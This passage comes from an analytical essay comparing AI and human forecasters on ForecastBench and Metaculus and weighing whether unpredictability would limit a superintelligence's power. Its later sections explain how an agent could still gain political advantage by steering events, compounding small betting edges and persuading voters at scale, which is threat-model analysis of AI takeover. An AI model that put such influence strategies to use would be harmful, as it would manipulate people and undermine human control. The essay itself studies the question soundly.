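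The Forecasting Research Institute, where Barbara Mellers is a scientific adviser, runs ForecastBench. Each round has 250 *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices, and 250 *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Entrants answer different sets of questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent reanalysis, explains how this works for market questions:

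Adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

Here p is the forecast, y is the outcome (1 or 0), and m is the market price on the day the forecast was due. A score below zero means the forecaster did better than the market.

Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February 2026, as a new name and format for contests it had held since 2024. Developers enter bots in a tournament of a few hundred questions, and ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answer about 100 of the same questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. To form a team of ten bots, Metaculus takes those that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot can't earn its place through luck on the shared questions. It then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compares the two. For a yes/no question the bots' score is

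100 × ln(p_bots / p_Pros)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the Pros gave it 70% and the bots 60%, the bots score −15.

### How the gap closed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters still led ForecastBench in October 2025, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. When Metaculus launched FutureEval four months later, its Pros had led in every season, and Metaculus projected that standard models would overtake them in mid-2027.

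The table shows the bot team's average score in each contest with the Pros. The last column converts this score to the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 70%.

| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval | Bots' forecast when Pros say 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
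| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 70% |

A change in the questions may partly explain the apparent decline in early 2025. The 2024 contests had only yes/no questions. Later ones also included numeric and multiple-choice questions, on which the Pros tended to have a larger lead.

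*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) has the most recent result, a p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams. The rough interval in the table comes from that value. Either team could really have been about six points better, so the contest shows that the gap has become small, but not which team is ahead. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine of ten in the spring.

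ForecastBench results showed the same trend by July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. The figures for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14–16%, so the evidence that they match superforecasters is weaker. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

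On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and bots. According to the Hindustan Times, the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that cup at 15%.

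### What parity means

None of these contests was a controlled comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares current AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the matter, but the institute agrees that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August.

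Dominus raises a deeper problem with ForecastBench, which shows entrants a ten-day-old market price before they answer. The table gives scores for market questions on the benchmark's 0–100 scale, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| 50% for every question | 50.0 |
| The institute's own simple AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
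| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price as an input, the simple models were barely more accurate than a coin toss, and even with it they were less accurate than the price alone. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. After he corrected for the number of tests, none was reliably more accurate. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to doing so, with Brier scores about 0.02 better than the market's, though the human forecasters had also seen the price.

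On market questions, parity means that the best people and the best AI system each improved a little on a crowd's estimate. The crowd may already have been close to the best forecast that public information allows, or better forecasts may be possible but nobody has yet found a way to make them.

Luck matters more in the Metaculus Cup, which has only about fifty questions. Alexander found that only two humans and two AI systems from the spring cup's top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer cup. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and many of them use AI for research. Telling the Future compares the tournament successes to exhibition matches.

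Some developers point to trading profits instead. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. People hear about him because he succeeded, but not about those who lost money with similar systems. Profits can also come from speed. Alexander notes that AI can search hundreds of markets a week for out-of-date prices, which people could also spot if they had the time. The trader told Alexander that he couldn't repeat this because he had already made the easy profits with his AI.

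### Questions that few contests ask

Nearly all this evidence concerns simple questions about the near future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions that have resolved are mostly those with the shortest time spans. The cup covers four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

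A government choosing between policies needs answers to *conditional* questions, such as how likely a recession is if a tax rises. In a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

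Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy *causes*. If voters tend to choose the opposition when the economy is failing, the economy will often be weak after the opposition wins, even if the opposition's policies do no harm. The institute plans to study causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on from there many times. That would give them a set of histories with the same starting point, like those Salganik and colleagues had in the Music Lab, although the real world is harder to forecast than a game.

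Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In mid-2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Since AI abilities tend to advance together, these misses may be one large error instead of many separate ones. But they could also mean that starting from a base rate, which works well elsewhere, fails when a trend has no close precedent.

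### Markets against simple models

Daniel Reeves has argued that there may be little room left for improvement. In one of the main studies on this question, he and his colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models (Goel et al., 2010). The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller for American football and 6% smaller for films' box-office receipts. Thousands of traders with money at stake had predicted only slightly better than models that used a few obvious variables, so perhaps most of the remaining error was chance.

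In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that the football result looks just as impressive on another scale. A model that uses only which team is playing at home has a typical error of 14.5 points. Adding both teams' win–loss records reduces the error by 0.8, and using the market price reduces it by another 0.4. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they seem to be points in the game's score.) The market's further improvement is therefore half as large as the improvement from the records. Relative to the home-advantage model, R² is 1 − (13.7/14.5)² ≈ 0.11 for the win–loss model and 1 − (13.3/14.5)² ≈ 0.16 for the market.

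For films, the simple model used the number of screens that would show the film and how often people had searched for it on Google. Those two inputs are enough to tell an obscure independent film from a Disney blockbuster, so they explained most of the predictable variation and left little for the market to add.

Alexander also argues that sport is a poor guide to politics because its organisers work to keep results uncertain. They use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams, since people wouldn't watch contests with predictable winners. The 2010 study addressed this objection in advance by looking separately at games between winning and losing teams. In those games, the market's typical error was 13.0 points and the win–loss model's was 13.5, still a small difference. But even a lopsided football game is much less certain than many political questions, such as whether the United States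 will bomb Canada next month.

Alexander's best evidence is from Metaculus, where the Pros' Brier scores are about 0.13 better than those of someone who always says 50%. The markets in the sports data were only 0.04 better. Part of the difference may come from base rates. If 30% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who said 30% every time would gain 0.04 without knowing anything about the individual questions. The other 0.09 would still be more than twice the sports figure.

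This shows that the limit found in sport doesn't apply to world events in general. The Pros' Brier score is still about 0.12 (0.25 − 0.13), and we can't tell from their lead over a coin toss whether most of that comes from chance or from their own mistakes, so we don't know how much more a better forecaster could gain.

Alexander suspects that the answers to some questions hardly depend on chance. He suggests that someone who understood AI and economics well enough could know almost for certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems doubtful, since the answer also depends on laws that nobody has drafted yet and wars that may not happen.

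### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. To estimate how far, he uses a version of Metaculus's scoring scale on which an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters 30, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He takes the size of a past advance as an "anchor" for the best possible AI's lead over the best humans. He also converts each score into the average probability that an AI with that score would give to events that a market priced at 50% and that later happened.

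| Anchor | Assumed lead over the best humans | Score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | As large as the markets' lead over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team | As large as the team's lead over professional superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess | Comparable to a three-pawn advantage over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

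For the chess anchor, Alexander notes that the best programs can now give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. He rounds this up to three pawns, which he takes to be about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then treats Samotsvety as the champion and the Pros as the grandmasters.

Alexander acknowledges that these estimates are rough. He guessed some of the scores and relied on AI for some of the arithmetic. The scale is also logarithmic, so equal steps on it don't represent equal progress. Samotsvety's score matters most. Alexander used about 50, based on the team's own published record, but a reviewer told him that 40 would be more realistic. The second anchor appears to be 50 + (50 − 35) = 65. With a score of 40, it would be 40 + (40 − 35) = 45, below the first anchor. The chess anchor depends on the same gap between Samotsvety and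 the Pros, so it would fall a lot too.

Chess also differs from forecasting because both players see the whole board and the game involves no chance, so a human falls short of perfect play only by miscalculating. In Lundberg and colleagues' terms, the whole shortfall is learning error. Forecasters also fall short of a perfect score for two reasons that more calculation would not remove: some relevant facts are unpublished, and some events depend on chance.

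### What an average of 54% would mean

A move from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, but it's an average that can hide large differences on single questions. Alexander doesn't work this out, but the calculation is short. Take 1,000 questions that a market prices at 50%, and suppose that a calibrated AI forecaster says 64% for half of them and 36% for the other half. Then 320 events from the first half occur and 180 from the second. Over those 500 events, its average forecast is

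(320 × 64% + 180 × 36%) / 500 ≈ 54%

An AI could gain four points on average while disagreeing with the market by 14 points on every question. A trader who paid 50 cents for a contract with a 64% chance of paying a dollar would expect a 28% profit before fees.

A calibrated forecaster whose probabilities differ from 50% by d, equally often in each direction, gives events that occur an average probability of 0.5 + 2d². The Brier score improves by d², so R² relative to the market price is d²/0.25. The table applies these formulas to Alexander's three figures.

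| Average on events that occur | Forecasts that produce it | R² relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 36% or 64% | 0.08 |
| 56% | 33% or 67% | 0.12 |
| 62% | 26% or 74% | 0.24 |

An AI could also average 54% by knowing the answer for certain on 8% of the questions and adding nothing to the market's forecasts on the rest. Such an AI would greatly help people whose decisions depended on one of those few questions, but nobody else.

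The room for improvement is also greatest when the market price is 50%. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If a market correctly prices such events at 5% on average, even perfect foresight would improve the Brier score by less than 0.05, compared with 0.25 for events priced at 50%. Spotting the rare exceptions could still be very valuable. On questions priced at 50%, even the AI in Alexander's chess scenario would remove only about a quarter of the market's squared error.

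## Whether the measured ceilings would hold for a superintelligence

Some writers think that whatever makes lives and politics hard to predict would also hold back a superintelligence. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. The best predictions of individual lives and social events are poor.
2. They are poor because of chance, and not because the forecasters lacked intelligence or data.
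3. The same is true of the events that decide who holds power.
4. Gains in social and political affairs depend on predicting such events.

If all four premises hold, a superintelligence would have little advantage over capable humans in those affairs. The fourth concerns what people need predictions for, so it could be false even if the first three were true.

### What kind of ceiling each study found

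The table compares the main cases, with the Brier score on the tournament's scale.

| Case | Unit | Horizon | Best score against baseline | Ceiling shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile Families Challenge | Child or household | 6 years | R² of 0.03 to 0.23 (average: 0) | Observed |
| 484 outcomes, same survey | Child, parent or household | 6 years | Median R² of 0.03; median skill of 0.01 over one variable | Observed |
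| Deaths, Danish registers | Person | 4 years | F1 of 0.44 (age and sex: 0.16) | Observed |
| Births, Dutch survey | Person | 3 years | F1 of 0.76 (demographics: 0.25) | Observed, and a simulated one of 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Births, Dutch registers | Person | 3 years | F1 of 0.59 (demographics: 0.19) | Observed, and a simulated one of 0.88 to 0.96 |
| Music Lab, sorted list | Song | One run of the market | Error 16% below a guess of equal shares | Given the songs and the audience |
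| Retweets | Tweet | Whole cascade | R² of 0.48 (average: 0) | Observed, and a simulated one of 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Political tournament | Event | About 100 days | Brier score of 0.25 in the first week (coin toss: 0.50) | Observed |
| Nuclear proliferation | Country | 25 years | R² of about 0.5 (base rate: 0) | Observed |
| US social trends | National average | 1 to 12 months | Clearly better than all simple methods on 1 of 12 series | Observed |
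| War deaths, second contest | Country or grid cell | 3 to 14 months | Past deaths alone ranked first at the halfway stage | Observed |

The first premise is true of grades, evictions, lifespans and hit songs, but less true of births and of political questions that resolve within months. So anyone stating the premise needs to specify which outcomes it covers and how far in advance they are predicted.

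The last column gives the second premise little support, because a low observed ceiling can have causes other than chance. Only the Music Lab and the simulated births provide much evidence about any other ceiling, and they support different conclusions.

The Music Lab's ceiling was low, and more intelligence would not have raised it without information about individual listeners. In the Dutch contest, by contrast, biological chance explained less than half of the gap between the best register model and perfect prediction, although the real ceiling is probably lower than the simulated one. The simulated ceiling for retweets is weaker evidence because it depended heavily on an assumption about how much posts differ.

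### More intelligence, more data or neither

A superintelligence could improve on these scores by drawing better conclusions from the same data or by obtaining new data, but some errors would remain either way.

In the studies of lives, accuracy hardly improved across a very wide range of methods, from simple to sophisticated. The Challenge's best team only just beat a simple regression, and language models did no better than established methods on the Dutch registers. These results don't rule out a superhuman method that does better, particularly one that uses outside knowledge of how lives unfold, but they show no upward trend that could be extrapolated to a superintelligence.

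In political forecasting, selecting good forecasters and combining their forecasts greatly reduced the error. Some of the earlier error therefore came from poor reasoning, contrary to the second premise.

New data look more promising for predicting lives, as the British essays and the Dutch questions about plans suggest. A superintelligence might also obtain records of people's messages, purchases and movements on a scale that no survey has matched. The Challenge's best model for grades left 81% of the squared error unexplained. If half of that came from facts that someone could have recorded by age nine, a forecaster who knew and understood those facts would reach an R² of about 0.6. If only a tenth did, the figure would be 0.27. The evidence so far is compatible with both, so nobody knows how much new data would improve predictions.

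Neither kind of improvement helps much with causes that don't exist yet, such as a road accident six years later.

### Multiplying possibilities

Anderson (2010) and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who was responding in 2016 to Bostrom's book on superintelligence, argued that the complexity of the world limits how useful intelligence can be. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) summarises their argument that a forecaster has to consider vastly more possibilities to see further ahead, so the resources needed grow exponentially. Lawrence adds that every model simplifies the world, and that the resulting errors build up until more computing power no longer helps. He compares intelligence to machining, where no tool achieves infinite precision.

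The number of possible futures limits forecasting less than it seems to, because a forecaster doesn't need to check them all. If each month can go in ten different ways, a year has 10¹² possible paths, and a computer a thousand times faster could check every path for only three more months. But a model that generates 1,000 random futures can estimate the probability of an event to within about three percentage points, however many paths there are. This is enough for a calibrated forecast, though not for certainty about which path the world will take.

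Lawrence's point about errors is harder to answer, because simulating more futures will not correct a model that is wrong about how the world works. In the accepted version of his paper, Sotala names three limits on long-term prediction: uncertainty in the data, uncertainty in the model, and computing time. A superintelligence would presumably have better models and more computing time, so the data could become the tightest limit.

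### Why the horizon grows so slowly

Chaos theory makes this limit precise. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to different results. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling even for a mind with unlimited memory and computing power. Their standard example is the weather. They write that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less accurately than the historical average for the place.

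Let e₀ be the error in the initial measurements and d the time in which an error doubles. After a time t, the error is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some size E. Solving e(T) = E for T gives the horizon:

T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

If the measurements become k times finer, e₀ shrinks to e₀/k and the horizon grows by d × log₂ k. Suppose, for illustration, that errors double every two days. Measurements a thousand times finer would then extend the horizon by about ten doublings, or 20 days, because 1,000 is about 2¹⁰. Measurements a million times finer would extend it by about 40 days. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times finer.

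In social affairs, even a thousandfold improvement may be out of reach. A poll of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making it a thousand times smaller would take a billion voters. Few countries have that many people. Even a forecaster who had asked everyone would still have to account for voters who lie or later change their minds.

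Some systems have an absolute limit on how far ahead they can be predicted. In turbulent fluids, small errors grow faster than large ones, so each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added two days, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, even perfect measurement would add only four days in all. Heninger and Johnson also point out that quantum uncertainty prevents perfect measurement, and that chaos can amplify atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects visible motion.

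A forecast horizon that grows slowly can still give someone a useful lead. Suppose people can forecast a system ten days ahead, and errors in the forecast double every two days. A superintelligence with measurements a thousand times finer could forecast the system about 30 days ahead. A government that knew of a bank run or a mutiny three weeks before its rivals did would have a considerable advantage.

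The result also depends on the doubling time. If errors in some political process doubled every six months, the same thousandfold improvement would extend the forecast by five years. Heninger and Johnson give no doubling time for societies, and it is unclear how anyone would measure one, because doing so would require two copies of a society that differ only slightly.

### Whether societies behave like the weather

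Nobody has shown that chaos governs social and political events. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave either chaotically or non-chaotically. They acknowledge that it is at least partly unsolved whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances into different decisions, but they think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. However, habits and institutions can damp small disturbances, so a person whose neurons fire a little differently each morning may still vote for the same party at every election.

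History gives some reason to expect that small causes can have large effects. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been different, and nobody could have foreseen how. This is a good argument against forecasts made before those men were born, but a much weaker one against forecasts over months or a few years, since Hitler was 43 when he took power and anyone could observe him by then.

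Kahneman and Klein went further and judged long-term political forecasting practically worthless, largely because of Tetlock's early results. Later scores for 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation suggest their judgment was too sweeping, though those scores are based on few countries.

Even where chaos rules out a specific forecast, the odds may still be predictable. One simple chaotic rule takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. Errors double at each step on average, so two starting values that differ by a millionth are unrelated after about 20 steps. Yet for almost any starting value, x spends exactly a third of the time below 0.25 in the long run. A forecaster asked about step 1,000 can't say where x will be, but can give a one in three chance that it will be below 0.25 and be perfectly calibrated.

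Climate scientists rely on the same distinction, as do political forecasters who start from a base rate. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. But they add that the statistics may drift unpredictably, or that the system may settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how it starts. The Music Lab resembles the second case, since each world developed its own stable ranking. Political base rates seem steady enough to be useful over months, but forecasters who relied on base rates underestimated AI progress year after year.

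Commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong object that it conflates two claims, since a superintelligence could be far from omniscient and still be far ahead of people. One commenter imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion clever, conscientious humans, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. It could not forecast next month's weather, but it would outperform humanity at a great many other things. The objection is fair as a criticism of the title, but Heninger and Johnson say that many tasks leave ample room to outperform humans, and they claim a low ceiling only for some.

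### How close people are to the limit

We can know that a limit exists without knowing how close people are to it. Sotala argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay near human ability, which depends on such things as the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain uses. This argument is strong for mathematics or engineering, where there may be much room for improvement. It is weaker if the ceiling is low, because forecasters of very different ability can all come close to it, as children and professors do when they predict coin tosses.

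Sotala also expects AI to build larger mental models. According to research he cites by Klein, people can usually track only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop. In one of Klein's examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to forecast Poland's move to a market economy. His forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had said it would. Sotala suggests a forecaster could add the government's caution to the next model.

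The missing variable is easy to name afterwards, but to use it in advance, the professor would have had to know how ministers would react to job losses that hadn't happened yet. Adding more causes to a model doesn't automatically make it more accurate either, because each one must also be estimated. In the forecasts of American social trends, simple models beat complex ones.

Sotala's better point is that predictability depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed good theories and instruments. He suggests that individual behaviour could become more predictable in the same way, and notes that software can judge personality from Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than a person's friends can. But this software, like the ability scores from the British children's essays, measures what someone is like now and doesn't forecast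 their future.

### A testable claim about geopolitics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found the leakage in the civil-war studies, have made a version of the argument that forecasting contests can test. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that machines far surpass people at chess because speed matters so much there. They think that most of the remaining error in forecasting is due to chance and that people are already close to the limit.

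In the terms used for the other studies, they claim that the ceiling in principle is only slightly above the observed ceiling. Neither they nor anyone else has measured the ceiling in principle for geopolitics. Sport offers some indirect support. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he asked an AI coding tool to repeat the 2010 comparison of markets and simple models using recent sports bets. It reported almost the same small lead for the markets, although people now bet far more money in them. Alexander couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result. Even if the result is right, it may not apply to wars.

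The claim rules out a meaningful AI lead but not parity, so the 2026 contests are compatible with it. If a ceiling is near, the AI systems' progress should slow as they approach it. The Metaculus bots gained almost 19 points on the professionals between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and only one more by the summer. But the margins of error are too wide to tell whether progress has slowed.

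A single contest could easily miss a real AI lead. Take an AI that matches the lowest of Alexander's three estimates. On questions that the professionals put at 50%, it says 64% or 36%, and it is calibrated. Its average lead on Metaculus's scale would be

100 × (0.64 × ln(0.64/0.50) + 0.36 × ln(0.36/0.50)) ≈ 4 points

The summer contest had a margin of error of about six points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point lead, Metaculus would need about five contests as noisy as the summer's, or two as precise as the spring's. It would need more if the answers to many questions were nearly certain in advance, because the AI's lead on those would be smaller.

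A second difficulty is the word "meaningfully", because Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. The top forecasters' scores are close enough for this allowance to matter. Recalibration alone improved the Metaculus bots' Brier scores by almost as much as the margin by which the best ForecastBench forecasts beat the market. With a generous allowance for calibration, the claim could still be judged correct even if AI clearly outperformed humans.

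Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, wrote in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He expected the contests to give a good indication within a year and a settled answer within two, which may be optimistic for questions that take years to resolve. A large AI lead would refute the claim about human forecasters, but a plateau would not prove that the theoretical ceiling is low, because all the systems might lack the same information.

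### Secrets, surprises and rivals

The third premise extends the argument to the events that decide who holds power, such as wars, coups and elections. No study has drawn a representative sample of these events. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues from experience that AI will not end surprises of this kind.

Part of Brenner's case is about data. Spies struggle to collect information on countries such as North Korea, governments restrict what their own analysts can see, and AI makes deception easier. These obstacles would hamper a superintelligence too, but they hide information rather than make events random. Someone who obtained a secret order to attack, for example, would forecast much better. This part of his case therefore supports a low ceiling given the data that governments usually have, but it is weak evidence about the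 ceiling in principle.

His historical cases are mostly about judgment. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States kept its spy planes away from Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. In 1973, Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too unlikely.

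Brenner concludes that AI cannot cure closed minds. This may well be true when leaders ignore an AI adviser, but we learn little from it about what the adviser could have predicted. If the evidence in 1973 was as strong as he describes, a forecaster without the intelligence chief's preconceptions should have given an attack a substantial probability. The case then counts against the second premise, because the failure came from bad reasoning about information Israel already had. Brenner replies that a humanlike machine would have its own quirks and biases, and that anything with a point of view can be surprised. That is true, but it doesn't show that the machine would be surprised as often as people are.

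His remaining argument is that political actors react to predictions. An umbrella doesn't stop the rain, he writes, whereas governments adjust to one another's moves. If a state learns that its rival expects an attack in the north, it can attack in the south. A forecaster can avoid some of these reactions by keeping the forecast secret, but acting on it often reveals it.

A rival can also make its decisions unpredictable on purpose by randomizing them, and the ceiling on predicting those decisions is low however intelligent the forecaster is. Suppose a smuggler tosses a coin each night to choose between two roads. The police will guess the right road half the time, and a superintelligence that knows everything about the smuggler except how the coin lands will do no better. One of the LessWrong commenters makes a similar point about agents who base their decisions on high-quality randomness.

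Few important political decisions are made at random. A government goes to war for reasons, and it has to move troops, fuel and money beforehand, which leaves traces. The more people a plan involves, the harder it is to hide. Random choice is also most useful for details such as the hour or the route, so an attacker may be able to hide those but not its general intention.

A rival's predictability also depends on what help it has. Brenner expects AI systems to compete with one another, both within and between governments. A superintelligence that faced only humans could study their habits and look for traces of their plans. Rivals with AI systems of similar ability could use those systems to find and remove such traces, or to plant false ones.

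## What can be gained without accurate prediction

Insurance companies make money without knowing whose house will burn down, because they know roughly how many houses burn each year and charge a little more than those fires cost them. This is a problem for the last premise of the argument that poor predictability would hold back a superintelligence, which was that gains in social and political affairs depend on predicting events. An agent could also gain by adjusting its plans as events unfold, by repeating a small advantage many times, by influencing large numbers of people, or by making outcomes more predictable, though each of these has limits.

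### Steering

In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish predicting an agent's moves from predicting the result. People can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, since they would have to play as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, their actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that they will reach their goals.

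Their point concerns what people can predict about an AI, and a related point applies to what the AI has to predict about the world. Stockfish can't predict its opponent's moves with certainty, but it can recalculate after each one. An agent that can adjust this way mainly needs to predict events up to its next chance to correct course.

Suppose that errors in forecasting a chaotic system double every two days, and that someone can measure its state to within 1% of its full range. Without correction, the error covers the whole range after about 13 days, and the forecast becomes useless. But if they measure again every day and can push the system back each time, the error grows only to about 1.4% between corrections. They could hold the system near a chosen state for years, even though they could not forecast its uncorrected course two weeks ahead. If they could act only every 20 days, the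 error would cover the whole range before each correction, and steering would fail.

Commenters on the essay by Heninger and Johnson disagree about how much this helps. One argues that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push in the right place grows into a large effect. Another replies that other agents with faster feedback can cancel the push, even if they are much less intelligent. The influence also fades once the agent loses contact with the system.

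Feedback is slow in much of politics. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades because developers had to improve them on real roads and, for safety, could expand testing only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn by experimenting on people or institutions, as with economic policy. A tax reform may take years to show results, and by then a recession or a new government may have obscured them.

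Some acts also leave no chance of correction. The leader of a failed coup rarely gets to try again, and a government can't take back a nuclear strike. The comparison with Stockfish is weaker for such acts. It also assumes that a superintelligence would be as far ahead of people in politics as Stockfish is in chess, which is the point in dispute. Steering is most promising where results arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm, as in online advertising or a long negotiation.

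### Small advantages, repeated

An advantage that barely matters once can matter enormously over many repetitions. Take the calibrated forecaster from Alexander's lowest estimate, who says 64% or 36% when the market price is 50%. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from any study of real trading. The forecaster bets on whichever side it thinks has a 64% chance, at even odds and without fees. If it stakes a share f of its wealth, the expected change in the logarithm of its wealth is

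g(f) = 0.64 ln(1 + f) + 0.36 ln(1 − f)

The expected gain in log wealth per bet, g, is largest when the forecaster stakes a fraction f = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 of its wealth each time, which gives g ≈ 0.04. Over 100 independent bets, made one after another, the expected gain in log wealth is about 4, so the forecaster typically multiplies its wealth by about 50. It does this even though it loses 36 of the 100 bets on average and its R² relative to the market is only 0.08. It still has a 9% chance of finishing with less than it started with.

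This would not last long in real markets. Large bets move the price, and other traders copy a successful strategy or stop offering the same odds. The bets may also depend on one another, and in the extreme case, a hundred contracts that all depend on the same event amount to a single bet. If a forecaster backs 20 candidates from one party and the polls have overstated that party's support everywhere, most of the bets could fail together.

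Decisive political choices are also few. Suppose a government repeatedly chooses between two options that look equally good, and picks the better one 64% of the time. It has a 99.8% chance of being right on most of 101 such choices, but only a 75% chance of being right on most of five. If one of the five is whether to go to war, a good record on the other four may not help much. But much political work consists of small, repeated decisions, such as which voters to contact or which legislators to lobby. A slight advantage could add up there, although its benefits wouldn't compound as automatically as money does.

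### Influence on many people

Suppose a message changes the minds of 3% of the people who read it, and a million people read it independently. The expected number of changed minds is 30,000, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 170

In a close election, the number of readers who change their minds is what matters. The sender can confidently predict that number to within about 1%, even if all anyone can say about a given reader is that they have a 3% chance of changing their mind.

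The calculation fails when people copy one another, as they did in the Music Lab. If ρ is the correlation between any two readers' responses, the standard deviation becomes

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where n is the number of readers and p is the chance that each changes their mind. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 170 to about 17,000. The message might then change almost nobody's mind or more than 60,000 people's. A sender who can watch the early responses could drop messages that fail and spend more on those that spread, but so could an opponent.

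### AI against expert persuaders

Researchers can test directly whether AI has an advantage in changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned them to a human or an AI system and didn't tell them which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

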